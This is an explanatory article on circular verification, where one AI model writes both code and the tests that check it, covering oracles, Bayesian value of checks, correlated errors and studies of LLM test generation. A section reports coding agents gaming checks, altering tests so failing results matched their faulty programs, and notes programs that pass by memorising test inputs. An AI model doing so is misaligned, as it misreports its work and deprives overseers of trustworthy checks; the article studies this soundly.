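# Circular verification: when the same AI model writes both the work and the check on it

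## What makes a check circular

Circular verification means checking a piece of work against a criterion that comes from the same AI model as the work and can share its errors. It arises because language models now write programs, answers and mathematical proofs (the *artifacts*), and often also the tests, judgements or formal statements that people use to decide whether to accept them (the *checks*). If the model misunderstood the task, the misunderstanding can end up in both the artifact and the check. The two then agree, and the artifact passes despite the error.

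The practice is already routine at some companies that build these models. Anthropic makes the Claude models and Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software on a user's instructions. In *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, a November post on the team's blog, Osmani (2026) says that Claude both writes and reviews about 90% of the team's code.

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the several steps that "Reviewed by Claude" covers. Before an engineer formally proposes a change, a second Claude agent reads it without seeing the conversation in which the first agent wrote it. More agents then look for bugs, others vote on each finding, and a classifier sorts the change by risk into tiers that require approval from zero, one or two people. Some parts of the code always need a person. In July, team members told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside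 Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that a human owner still reads every change to the most critical code, while Claude alone increasingly reviews changes to the outer layers. Between June and September the number of merged changes more than doubled, and according to Wang the share that the team later had to undo fell by more than 40%. That is a good sign for the process as a whole, but a team undoes only the mistakes that somebody notices, and a mistake shared by the code and the check is among the harder ones to notice.

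### Tests, oracles and specifications

A *requirement* is what the user wants, usually stated in ordinary language. To test whether a program meets it, someone runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) calls the two parts of a test the test prefix, which runs the program, and the *oracle*, which captures the correct result. For a calculator, the prefix might be "add 3 and 5" and the oracle "the answer must be 8".

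A computer can easily produce thousands of prefixes, the inputs to a test, but the expected result has to come from somewhere else. Software engineers call the difficulty of getting it the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. It also defines an ideal oracle, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer but which nobody can know except in the most trivial cases. Real oracles fall short of this ideal. An oracle is unsound if it accepts some behaviour that the ground truth rejects, which lets a wrong artifact pass (a *false acceptance*). It is incomplete if it rejects some behaviour that the ground truth accepts, which makes a correct artifact fail (a *false alarm*).

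A *specification* serves as an oracle for all inputs at once. It states the required behaviour in a formal language, precisely enough to prove that a program satisfies it. The proof covers every input, but it establishes only that the program matches the specification, not that the specification matches the requirement. A check can also be much looser than an oracle or a specification, as when a model reads an answer and gives an opinion on it. This is called *self-verification* when the answer is the model's own.

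A check of any of these kinds is informative only if an error in the artifact would have a real chance of changing the check's result. If someone misremembers a telephone number and compares what they wrote down with their memory, they would catch a writing error but not the false memory, because the false memory is what they are comparing against.

### A worked example: free delivery

Suppose a shop requires delivery to be free for orders of 50 or more and to cost 5 otherwise. A model reads the threshold as "more than 50" and writes the following program.

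```
def delivery_charge(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

It then writes three tests, for orders of 80, 50 and 20.

```
assert delivery_charge(80) == 0
assert delivery_charge(50) == 5
assert delivery_charge(20) == 5
```

All three tests pass. They also reach 100% *line coverage*, meaning that every line of the program runs at least once during testing. The order of 80 reaches the line that returns 0, and the other two reach the last line. Yet every customer who spends exactly 50 pays 5 too much. Coverage can't reveal this error because it records only which lines ran, not what they should have returned.

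The middle test is worse than having no test, because its oracle accepts a charge of 5, which is wrong, and would reject a charge of 0, which is right. If a colleague later repairs the program by changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to", the test will fail. A test that passes on the faulty program and fails on the corrected one is a *fault-enforcing test*. The goal is *fault detection*, where the test fails on the faulty program and passes on the correct one.

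Now suppose the model had understood the requirement, meant to write "at least 50", and left out the equals sign. The program would be identical, but the tests would differ because the model would write them from its correct understanding.

| Order total | Charge under the requirement | Charge the program returns | Expected charge in the test, after a misreading | Expected charge in the test, after a typing slip |
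|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The test for an order of 50 fails after the typing slip but passes after the misreading. Whether an author's own tests would catch an error depends on the stage at which it was made, and the code alone doesn't show that. A slip, a wrong variable or a forgotten line comes after the author has understood the task, so it affects the code but not the expected results. Self-written tests are good at finding such errors. An error in understanding the task affects both the code and the expected results, which makes it a *shared error*.

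Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, put this in symbols. Let S be the written description of the task and Ŝ the builder's interpretation of it. The builder derives both the program P and the tests T from Ŝ. When Ŝ differs from S, P can pass T even though both disagree with S, and this can happen even if the builder works diligently and in good faith.

A missing test is a different and more ordinary problem. If the model had tested only orders of 80 and 20, the tests would again have passed with full coverage, because none of them tested the boundary. Sion and April call this incomplete self-evidence, and it can happen even when the author has understood everything. Adding one more test fixes it, provided the expected result is right. In the circular case, the boundary test already exists, so a reviewer who skims the list of inputs will see 50 and move on.

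### The oracle problem before language models

Human programmers have the same weakness. In *The Art of Software Testing* (quoted in University of Auckland course slides, 2015), Myers warns that a programmer who has misunderstood the problem will probably "carry the same misunderstanding into tests of his or her own program". This is why programmers have long been advised to avoid testing their own work.

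Automatic test generators can take a test's expected results from the very program being tested. EvoSuite, a tool for Java programs, uses a genetic algorithm to evolve sets of test inputs that exercise more of the program's branches. It has no description of what the program should do, so it fills in the expected results by running the program and recording the output. *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* (Fraser, Staats and colleagues, 2015) explains that these assertions reflect observed behaviour, not intended behaviour. If such a tool ran the delivery program with an order of 50, it would record the charge of 5 as correct.

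The EvoSuite website describes the assertions as a summary of current behaviour that protects against future defects. If a later change breaks something that works today, the recorded test will fail. To catch faults already in the program, a person has to read the assertions and correct the wrong ones. Fraser and colleagues tested how well people do this in two experiments, in which a total of 97 participants wrote tests for Java classes with planted faults, either by hand or starting from EvoSuite's output. Using the tool raised coverage by as much as 300% but did not measurably increase the number of faults participants found.

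Unlike EvoSuite, a language model can read the requirement, the comments and the names in the code, and infer from them what the program is supposed to do. Konstantinou and colleagues tested how far four models could do this on 24 Java projects. The models' oracles still mostly followed what the code did. They were up to 15.4% better when the tests used names that developers had chosen, which fits the idea that the models use words as clues to intent. The four models, which include GPT-3.5-turbo, are far behind current ones, so the size of the effect may well have changed.

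The older tools were easier to deal with in one respect, because anyone who uses EvoSuite knows where its expected results come from. With a language model, the 5 in the delivery test might come from the requirement, from the code, or from a misreading that shaped both the code and the test, and the finished test looks the same in every case.

### What an author and a checker can share

Most obviously, the work and the check can share a conversation. A model that writes a program and then its tests in one session still has the program, and any reasoning that led to it, in its context. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) describes how faulty code becomes part of the context that shapes everything the model generates afterwards, so a misread boundary condition can carry over into the tests. In the delivery example, the model writes the expected charge for an order of 50 just below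 the line with the wrong comparison.

A new session removes the earlier conversation only if nothing carries over. Sion and April point out that a second agent can inherit the first agent's interpretation by reading its code, rationale or tests, so handing the tests to "a separate agent" does not by itself separate the check from the work. The second Claude agent in Anthropic's process starts from a fresh context but still sees the change itself, as any reviewer must.

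Separate authorship reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. Even if nothing carries over from author to checker, both may still be the same model, with the same training data and learned habits. If a model tends to turn thresholds into a strict "greater than", a fresh copy of it will too. Sion and April therefore expect some correlation between the two to remain, and they treat its size as a question for experiment. They also cite an older experiment by Knight and Leveson, who found that independently developed versions of a program failed in correlated ways.

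The requirement can also be ambiguous, and then author and checker may read it the same way even if they have nothing else in common. Suppose a customer of the shop fills a basket worth 55 and applies a voucher for 10. It is unclear from the requirement whether the order counts as 55 or 45. The program and the tests may both use the total before the voucher, and so may a model from another company or a human colleague, because most readers understand the sentence that way. This can hardly be called an error until the shop has said which total it wanted, and more checking against the same sentence cannot settle the question. Barr and colleagues observe that when no automatic source of expected results is adequate, the final source is a person, who may know the informal expectations and norms that nobody wrote down.

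A checker can ask about an ambiguity in the description it works from. In one part of their experiment, Sion and April deliberately left five points open in the description of a small document service, including how to ignore the difference between upper and lower case in letters outside the basic English set. A verifier that saw only the description, not the code, raised that question in four of five runs. The builder never raised it when testing its own program. No verifier asked whether an administrator may read everybody's documents, so keeping the verifier away from the code helps but doesn't guarantee that it will ask about every ambiguity.

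### Shared errors and weakened checks

A wrong program can also pass its check because the agent changed the check. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) document both causes in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*. They gave six models 17 tasks in finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures deform by dividing them into small pieces. The models worked as agents, writing, running and revising their own programs, and 249 of the programs they submitted as finished failed the benchmark's independent evaluation.

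In 71 of those cases (28.5%), the program and the agent's reference calculations shared an error or an unexamined assumption. In a task on how a material hardens as it deforms, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, misinterpreted a material parameter and used the same misinterpretation to work out the expected results. Its program passed its own tests but failed four of the benchmark's five checks. In 30 cases (12.0%, with some possible overlap), the agent altered a test, or its interpretation of the result, so that a discrepancy went away. When Kimi K3's program did not reproduce a correct expected value for a stress in a closely related task, the model replaced that value with a calculation that matched the program.

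In the stress task, a test had failed, so there was evidence of the mistake that anyone could find by comparing successive versions of the test file. The misinterpreted parameter never produced such evidence, so there was nothing to conceal. It is harder to say whether an agent that rewrites a test is acting deliberately, since tests are sometimes wrong and the agent may have concluded that this one was.

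These percentages rely on labels assigned by AI judges, and in 145 of the 249 cases the three initial judges did not fully agree, so a fourth model decided. They are also percentages of failures. The agents submitted 926 programs in all, so shared errors appeared in about 8% of submissions. The figure can be zero on easier tasks. Sion and April found no shared misreading in their own study because, with three small services and precise descriptions, the builder's final program was correct in all 15 runs, which left no error to share.

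An agent can also defeat a check without editing it. Sion and April argue that when the work ends once the tests pass, the tests act as a reward, and that far more programs pass a given handful of tests than do what the user wanted. For example, a program can pass by merely memorising the test inputs, without doing what the user wanted.

Precautions against tampering are fairly simple. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop*, a page from a course for users, recommends using a hook, a small script that runs automatically, to block any edit to the test files while the agent repairs the code. The page calls a test "proof the bug is gone" if it predates the repair and the agent could not rewrite it. That is right as long as the test's expected result is right. If the three delivery tests were locked in the same way, the customer who spends exactly 50 would still pay for delivery, and an agent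 that noticed the mistake could no longer correct the test.

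## How to calculate what a passing check is worth

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 700 are correct. A check passes 95% of the correct programs (665) and 75% of the wrong ones (225). Of the 890 programs that pass, 74.7% are correct. Without the check, a program picked at random has a 70% chance of being correct, so a pass raises that chance by less than five percentage points.

Three numbers determine the result. Call the share of artifacts that are correct before anyone checks them *a*, the share of correct artifacts that pass *c*, and the false acceptance rate *f*. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that an artifact is correct once it has passed:

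```
P(correct | pass) = a·c / (a·c + (1 − a)·f)
```

The numerator is the share of all artifacts that are both correct and accepted. The denominator adds the share that are wrong and accepted. The table keeps *a* at 70% and *c* at 95% and varies only *f*.

| False acceptance rate | Correct among accepted | Correct among rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 86% | 72.0% | 45.5% |
| 75% | 74.7% | 31.8% |
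| 30% | 88.1% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 95.7% | 11.5% |
| 1% | 99.6% | 10.5% |

The 75% and 86% rows are illustrations that assume tests detect 25% and 14% of faults. Those rates come from an experiment, described in the next section, that used deliberately hard faults. Ordinary mistakes may be easier to catch.

The same formula is simpler with odds, because the odds after a pass are the odds before it multiplied by *c*/*f*. In this example the odds start at 7 to 3, and a false acceptance rate of 75% multiplies them by only 1.27. If wrong programs pass as often as correct ones, the multiplier is 1 and a pass is no evidence that the program is correct. Being 95% sure that an accepted program is correct requires a false acceptance rate below about 12%, and being 99% sure requires about 2%.

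Failing a check can be much stronger evidence than passing it. The check in the first example rejects 110 programs, of which only 35 are correct, so a rejection lowers the chance that a program is correct from 70% to 32%. Even a check that misses most faults can be worth running because its rejections are informative.

Readers can easily credit the check for accuracy that came from the model. If 95% of the programs are correct to begin with, 96% of those accepted by the same weak check are correct, and almost all of that comes from the starting accuracy.

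The false acceptance rate also depends on which mistakes the wrong programs contain, so it isn't fixed for a given way of writing tests. Suppose that, for the two errors in the free-delivery example, self-written tests catch every typing slip and no misreading. If the 300 wrong programs consist of 150 slips and 150 misreadings, the false acceptance rate is 50%, and checking raises accuracy from 70% to 81.6%. A better model might make only 30 slips but just as many misreadings. Its accuracy before checking is 82%, but 150 of its 180 wrong programs pass, and checking raises accuracy only to 83.9%. The false acceptance rate is higher for the better model, even though the tests are no worse, because slips make up a smaller share of its wrong programs.

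### Verifier gain

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use the difference between the accuracy before and after checking as a measure in its own right. *Verifier gain* is the accuracy of the answers a verifier accepts minus the accuracy of all answers. In the symbols above, it is

```
gain = P(correct | pass) − a
     = a·(1 − a)·(c − f) / (a·c + (1 − a)·f)
```

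The gain is 4.7 percentage points when *f* is 75% and 2.0 points when it is 86%. It cannot exceed 1 − *a*, which is 30 points for a model that is right 70% of the time. If a verifier accepts a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones, the gain is negative and the user would do better without it. A verifier's overall accuracy can hide a low or negative gain. In this example, a verifier that accepts every answer is right 70% of the time, but its gain is zero.

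Lu and colleagues chose this measure because it predicts how much results improve when a model keeps producing answers until the verifier accepts one. They tested this with all 144 pairings of 12 models as solver and verifier, allowing up to ten attempts and keeping the last answer if the verifier rejected them all. The predicted gain tracked the actual improvement, more closely with ten attempts than with three. They then used the measure to compare verifiers from the solver's model family with verifiers from other families.

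Sampling again can help less than the formula suggests when problems differ in difficulty. For example, a model might always solve half its problems and never solve the other half. If a verifier passes 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, 83% of the answers it accepts will be correct, a gain of 33 points. But no number of new attempts will produce a correct answer to the hard half, so the model still solves only 50% of the problems. In this case, the check only helps decide which answers to throw away.

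### Two checks that miss the same faults

A natural response to a weak check is to add another. If two checks each miss 30% of faults, and they miss independently, 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of faults will get past both. But if the same model wrote both checks, their misses are unlikely to be independent.

Let each check miss a share *q* of faults, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if knowing that one check missed a fault tells us nothing about the other, and 1 if they miss exactly the same faults. For two yes-or-no events that are equally common, the correlation is the chance that both happen, minus *q*², divided by *q*(1 − *q*). Rearranging gives

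```
P(both miss) = q² + r·q(1 − q)
```

With *q* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.5, both checks miss 0.09 + 0.105 = 19.5% of faults, more than twice the 9% that independent checks would miss. The second check catches 70% of all faults but only 35% of those the first check missed.

This can go into the first formula. If 70% of programs are correct at the start, a program that passes one such check is 88.1% likely to be correct. Requiring a second pass raises this to 91.5% with the correlation and 95.9% without it, assuming the two checks raise false alarms independently. The second check also increases the share of correct programs that are rejected from 5% to 9.75%.

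Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the version for checks with different miss rates, q₁ and q₂:

```
P(both miss) = q₁·q₂ + r·√(q₁(1 − q₁)·q₂(1 − q₂))
```

They point out that a more diverse checker isn't necessarily better, because it may also make more errors. For example, if the second check instead misses 50% of faults but has a correlation of only 0.2 with the first, the two together miss 19.6%, which is no improvement.

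The error rates of two checkers don't alone determine how often both will be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two checkers with error rates of 10% and 5%. Both will be wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and 5% of the time if the better checker errs only when the other does. To find out which figure is closer, someone has to test both checkers on the same set of known faults.

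### More than two checks

When *n* checks have the same correlation *r* with one another, a formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent checks that would be worth as much:

```
effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)
```

Averaging many verdicts partly cancels independent errors but cancels correlated errors less. If the errors have correlation *r*, the effective number of independent checks never exceeds 1/*r*, however many checks one adds. At a correlation of 0.5, two checks are worth 1.33 independent ones, and a thousand are worth just under 2.

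Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this in a kind of training where a model answers each mathematics problem eight times and a rule-based program marks the answers against the known solution. The program makes errors, for instance when a correct answer takes an unexpected form. Across 24,998 groups of eight answers from one small model, these errors had a correlation of 0.53, which makes eight samples worth about 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was near zero for answers with units or percent signs, and high for those with fractions or square roots. Xin studied one automatic checker marking eight answers, which is different from checking the same piece of work eight times, and notes that some of the correlation may reflect how hard each problem was.

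*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) comes closer to the case of several checkers. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas equally accurate judges with independent errors would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli counted a verdict as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human readers, so some "errors" may be defensible readings of sentences that people dispute.

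The effective number is a guide to averages and votes, but it does not give the chance that every check misses a fault, which is what matters if an artifact must pass them all. For example, suppose there are four equally common kinds of fault and three checks. All three checks miss the first kind, and each check also misses a different one of the other three kinds. Each check then misses half the faults and each pair jointly misses a quarter, as independent checks would, so the correlation between any two checks is zero. Yet all three together miss 25% of faults, twice the 12.5% that independence predicts.

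Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general point and finds the same pattern in practice. All 67 models in the study were wrong on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while estimates from their pairwise correlations came to little more than 2%. The 5.2% is a rough figure because it rests on so few problems, and an error in the answer key would also make every good model look wrong at once. Still, the estimates were too low, which is the dangerous direction because it makes a passing check seem worth more than it is.

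### Why independent authors fail together

Long before language models, engineers hoped to get very reliable software through *N-version programming*, in which several people or teams write the same program separately and the computer uses the majority's output. Some also proposed testing the versions against each other by running two of them on huge numbers of inputs and assuming the output was correct whenever they agreed, so nobody would have to work out the expected results. Both ideas depend on the programs rarely failing on the same input.

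*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that independently written programs do not fail independently if some inputs are harder than others. This is true even if the programmers never copy, communicate or share training. Suppose that 90% of inputs are easy and 10% are hard, and that of all the programs people might write, 1% would fail on each easy input and 41% on each hard one.

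| | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| One program fails | 1% | 41% | 5% |
| Two programs both fail | 0.01% | 16.81% | 1.69% |

For any particular input, the two programs fail independently, so the chance that both fail is the square of the chance that one does. But averaged over all inputs, both fail 1.69% of the time, almost seven times the 0.25% one would get by squaring the overall failure rate. This is because when one program fails, the input is probably hard, so the other is likely to fail too.

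In general, if θ is the share of possible programs that fail on a given input, then

```
P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ
```

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so the programs fail independently overall only in that case. Even programs that rarely fail can fail together far more often than chance would predict if their failures fall on the same hard inputs.

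A vote among three programs in the example would fail 3.7% of the time, compared with 5% for a single program and 0.7% for three that failed independently. Voting raises the chance of failure on inputs that most programs get wrong. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a majority of three will fail on it 65% of the time. In one calculation with assumed failure rates, Eckhardt and Lee needed 17 versions to get the chance of failure below one in a billion. Five would have been enough if the versions failed independently.

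The argument also applies to checks if we replace inputs with faults and programs with test suites. It still applies when one model writes the suites in separate sessions.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each student tested their own program, which then had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set of 200 for each program to avoid filtering out faults that several programs shared.

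They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a trusted reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

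Some of the mistakes were easy for different students to make. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, one can measure the angle at one of them, which must be either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, because the rest of their code differed. Whenever the second program failed, so did the first. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities.

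The result annoyed advocates of N-version programming. Algirdas Avizienis, one of the method's inventors, and several of his former students argued that the programs came from a casual classroom exercise, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the six-page specification left little room for diversity. They thought a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults beforehand.

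In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, a lower rate than any Avizienis's group had published. Programs had to pass the 200 tests to enter the experiment, and the students also did their own testing. On diversity, they reply that their specification was short because it left out how to solve the problem, while one of their critics' specifications ran to 64 pages and prescribed the algorithms.

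I think two of Knight and Leveson's replies are decisive on the narrow question of independence. None of the critics' experiments had tested for it statistically. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics ran that test on 20 programs from four universities and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson. A more careful process might well reduce the correlation, but nobody had shown that this would eliminate it. Michael Lyu, another of the critics, still disagreed that the matter was settled in 2005, when Cai, Lyu and Vouk's *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* called it "a debatable topic".

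Knight and Leveson also doubted that more testing would have helped much, because test writers are likely to make the same mistakes as programmers. They claimed only that independence had failed for this one problem, not that N-version programming was useless.

### Repetitions with language models

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification and coding agents in place of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages to get 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

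That is 3.7 times the expected number, compared with about ten times in 1986. The lower ratio doesn't show that the agents were more independent than the students, because the count treats an input the same way whether two programs fail on it or eighteen do. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several companies' agents, though none of the programs from OpenAI's Codex failed.

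Ron and colleagues trace most of the failures to weaknesses in the specification. This fits a few cases where the specification was ambiguous about angles, but the circle mistake looks more like bad geometry than a reasonable reading of an unclear sentence.

They also tried every possible vote among three of the 48 programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote, which they take as strong evidence that the method is useful. But much of the improvement comes from outvoting one very bad program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting removes errors that only one of the three programs makes, but the worst votes still failed on 419 inputs. The numbers fit a simple explanation, in which 18 programs fail on nearly the same 419 inputs and a vote fails there whenever it includes at least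 two of them. That is true of 31% of the possible votes, and 31% of 419 is about 131, the average they found.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how common shared failures are across 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models and five languages. On average, 65.9% of program pairs failed on the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would predict, and 71.8% did so on edge cases such as the largest permitted input. Voting among three programs gave 43% of the improvement expected if their failures were independent, but only 27% when the same model wrote all three. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

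Nogueira and colleagues left out problems that nearly all or almost none of the programs solved, and they did not use the strongest models available, so these percentages may not hold for current models on everyday work. Still, their reading of about 650 faulty programs shows that programs can fail on different tests and share the same misunderstanding. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same underlying fault.

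Two programs can fail on the same input but return different wrong answers, in which case comparing them reveals an error. The comparison misses the error if the wrong answers match. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often language models' wrong answers match. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often.

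## Writing tests before or after the code

Anyone who lets a model test its own program has to decide what the model can see while it writes the tests. For the free-delivery program, that could be the shop's requirement, the code, or both. Most test-generation tools show the model the code. If the code is wrong, the model may use the code's wrong results as the expected results in its tests.

### Hiding the code from the test writer

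In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis measured how much this matters for five models: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. They took tasks from three public collections of Python problems. Each task has a description, a correct reference program and reference tests. HumanEval+ (164 tasks) and MBPP (974) contain short exercises. BigCodeBench (1,140) is harder and uses 139 software libraries.

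The models first wrote ten programs for each task. The researchers threw out the correct programs, those that crashed, and those that failed more than half of the reference tests, since almost any test would expose these. For each task, they kept the remaining program that failed the fewest reference tests. So every program in the experiment was wrong, but only on a few inputs.

The models then wrote tests for these programs under different conditions. In one, the model started a new session and had only the task description. In another, it continued a conversation in which a user had asked for the program and the model had answered with the faulty one, which is how many people use a coding assistant. The models could repair tests that did not compile, but they could not change expected results after a test failed.

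Tests written from the description alone detected 25% of the faults, compared with 14% for tests written after the faulty code. All five models did better without the code.

The benefit came from withholding the faulty program from the model, not from writing the tests first. The program already existed when the model wrote tests from the description. A developer who already has the code can get the same benefit by opening a new session and supplying only the requirement.

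The researchers also tried leaving the code in view and prompting the model more carefully. They asked it to summarise the code in words first, to reason step by step about the expected behaviour (*chain-of-thought*), or to draft the tests and then answer questions meant to expose mistakes in them (*chain-of-verification*). None of these approaches did as well as the description alone, and the table shows by how many percentage points each fell short.

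| Model | Same conversation as the code | Description and code | Summary of the code | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.6 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13.8 | 15.2 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 17.7 | 18.2 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.6 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9 | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 |

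One figure in the first column and one in the chain-of-thought column may be misprints, because the published averages (11.7 and 13.4 points) are each a point lower than the averages calculated from the columns. The conclusion doesn't depend on these two figures. Built-in reasoning made no obvious difference either. GPT-5-mini used it and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did not, yet both lost about 14 points when they wrote the tests in the same conversation as the code.

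Tests written from both the description and the code detected only 1.9 points more faults on average than tests written from the code alone, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. One possible reason is that a model has to interpret a description but can trace the code to get a definite answer for every input, such as a charge of 5 for an order of 50.

For the MBPP tasks, the researchers used three degraded versions of each description, which left out information, used vaguer words or garbled the formatting. Tests written from these versions alone still detected between 10.6 and 14.0 points more faults than tests written from the original description and the code together.

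### Running the right input with the wrong answer

The usual measures of test quality did not reveal the problem. Depending on the model, tests written from the descriptions ran 95.7% to 99.2% of the lines of code, and tests written after the code ran 95.2% to 98.8%. The number of tests was not a better guide. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4,374 tests from the descriptions and 7,789 with chain-of-verification, but the larger set detected fewer faults.

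To see what was going wrong, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis distinguish triggering a fault from detecting it. A test *triggers* a fault if the faulty program and the correct one give different outputs on its input, whatever result the test expects. In the delivery example, any test with an order of 50 triggers the fault, but only one that expects the correct charge of 0 detects it.

Tests written from the description had the highest detection rates but often the lowest triggering rates. Tests written with the code in view were often better at reaching the fault but detected fewer faults, probably because their expected outputs were wrong, though the researchers did not check those outputs one by one.

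*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) supports this explanation. The study also used Python functions with deliberately difficult faults, but it gave models inputs known to trigger the faults and an explicit description of the required behaviour. The models' tests still detected at most about 30% of the faults, so finding the right input is evidently not the main difficulty.

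### How faulty code changes the expected results

In an earlier experiment, Konstantinou and colleagues (2024) asked models to judge existing assertions, the lines in a test that compare the output with the expected result. The models saw each correct assertion once beside correct code and once beside code with a planted fault. When shown the whole class and its documentation, GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of correct assertions beside correct code and 47% beside faulty code. DeepSeek V3's acceptance rate fell from 55% to 39%. Across all four models and three kinds of prompt, the drop ranged from 6 to 16 percentage points.

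The researchers conclude that models classify assertions by what the code does, not by what it should do. I think this experiment only partly supports that conclusion. The models also rejected more *wrong* assertions when the code was faulty, so they may have become more likely to reject any assertion. The experiment also included no wrong assertions written to match the faulty code, which are the ones that matter most for circular verification.

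Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, compared the tests that models write from faulty code with those they write from repaired code. They used 318 methods (functions belonging to a class) from 17 open-source Java projects, each with a real fault and the developers' later repair. Eleven models wrote tests from the faulty version and, separately, from the repaired one. When the models saw the faulty version, 3.84% of their tests were fault-enforcing, meaning they passed only on the faulty code, compared with 0.46% when they saw the repaired version. Of the tests written from the faulty version, 2.98% detected the fault, compared with 8.51% of those written from the repaired version.

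These percentages are small because most tests check behaviour that the fault doesn't affect. Counting methods makes the effect easier to see. Given only the faulty code, the average model wrote at least one fault-enforcing test for 62 of the 318 methods and at least one fault-detecting test for only 45.

Many real methods have no written requirement. Zhao and colleagues therefore had the model read the code and describe what the method was *meant* to do. They gave the test writer that description instead of the code. In a more thorough version, the model also looked for mistakes and omissions before writing the description.

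| What the test writer saw | Methods with a fault-detecting test | Methods with a fault-enforcing test |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 45 | 62 |
| Faulty code and a model-written description | 52 | 61 |
| Only the surrounding class, without the method's code | 55 | 29 |
| Model-written description in place of the code | 73 | 48 |
| Description written after a search for mistakes | 87 | 42 |

The models detected faults in more methods without the code or a description than with the faulty code. The generated description helped a good deal when it replaced the code, but much less when the models were given both. That may be why summaries failed in the Luxembourg experiment, where the models were also given the code.

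A description derived from faulty code can also repeat the fault. Two people read 636 of the descriptions and found that 15% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 21% of those written by Qwen3-Coder-Plus did so. More than half of the methods that ended up with tests that enforced the fault had such descriptions. A description generated from code is a reasonable fallback when nobody has written down the requirement, but a written requirement is better.

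Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, found that adding a description to faulty code helped more than the Luxembourg results suggest. They tested eleven older models, including GPT-4, on three collections of programming tasks. On average, tests written from the faulty code alone detected its fault 42% of the time, compared with 63% for tests written from both the code and the description, and 69% for tests written from the description alone.

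Huang and colleagues picked a faulty program for each task at random, so many of the faults were probably easy to expose with an ordinary test based on the description. The Luxembourg team kept the faults that were hardest to expose. Both experiments found that the description alone worked better than the description with the faulty code.

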